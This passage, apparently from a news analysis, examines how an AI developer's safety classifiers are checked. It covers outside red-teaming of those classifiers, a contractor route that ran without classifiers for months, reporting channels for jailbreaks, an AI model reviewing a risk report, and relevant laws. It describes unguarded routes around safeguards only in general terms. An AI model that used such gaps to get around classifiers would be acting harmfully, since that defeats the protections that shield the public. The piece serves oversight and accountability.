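Developers do most of the checking themselves. Anthropic says classifiers run on every user request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It also says it keeps an inventory of where its models are available and whether each platform still has the protections Anthropic describes.

Anthropic's broader policy, revised in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Under one of them, developers should make a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. In its February risk report, Anthropic judged that it met this standard. By then, the contractor platforms had been without classifiers for about nine months.

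Outside evaluators mostly test how well safeguards work where they are switched on. Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI have all attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers. These tests can find a jailbreak, but they would not reveal that another route to the model has no classifier unless the evaluators could use that route too.

Outsiders can find such gaps in other ways, as the tip about the contractors' access key showed. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists several channels for reporting problems, including an email address for jailbreaks and rewards for finding weaknesses in the classifiers. Anthropic also has a policy, updated in March 2026, for employees who want to report that the company is breaking its own safety rules.

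An outside audit of where the safeguards run would be a more thorough check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of its risk reports, but had not done so for the August report. Anthropic did have Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal documents and messages, and published the model's criticisms. That is a useful check on candor, but the reviewer was the company's own product and the review took only 24 minutes.

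California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Neither law names particular safeguards, so a developer's own framework and risk assessment largely determine whether it must keep a given classifier running on every route.
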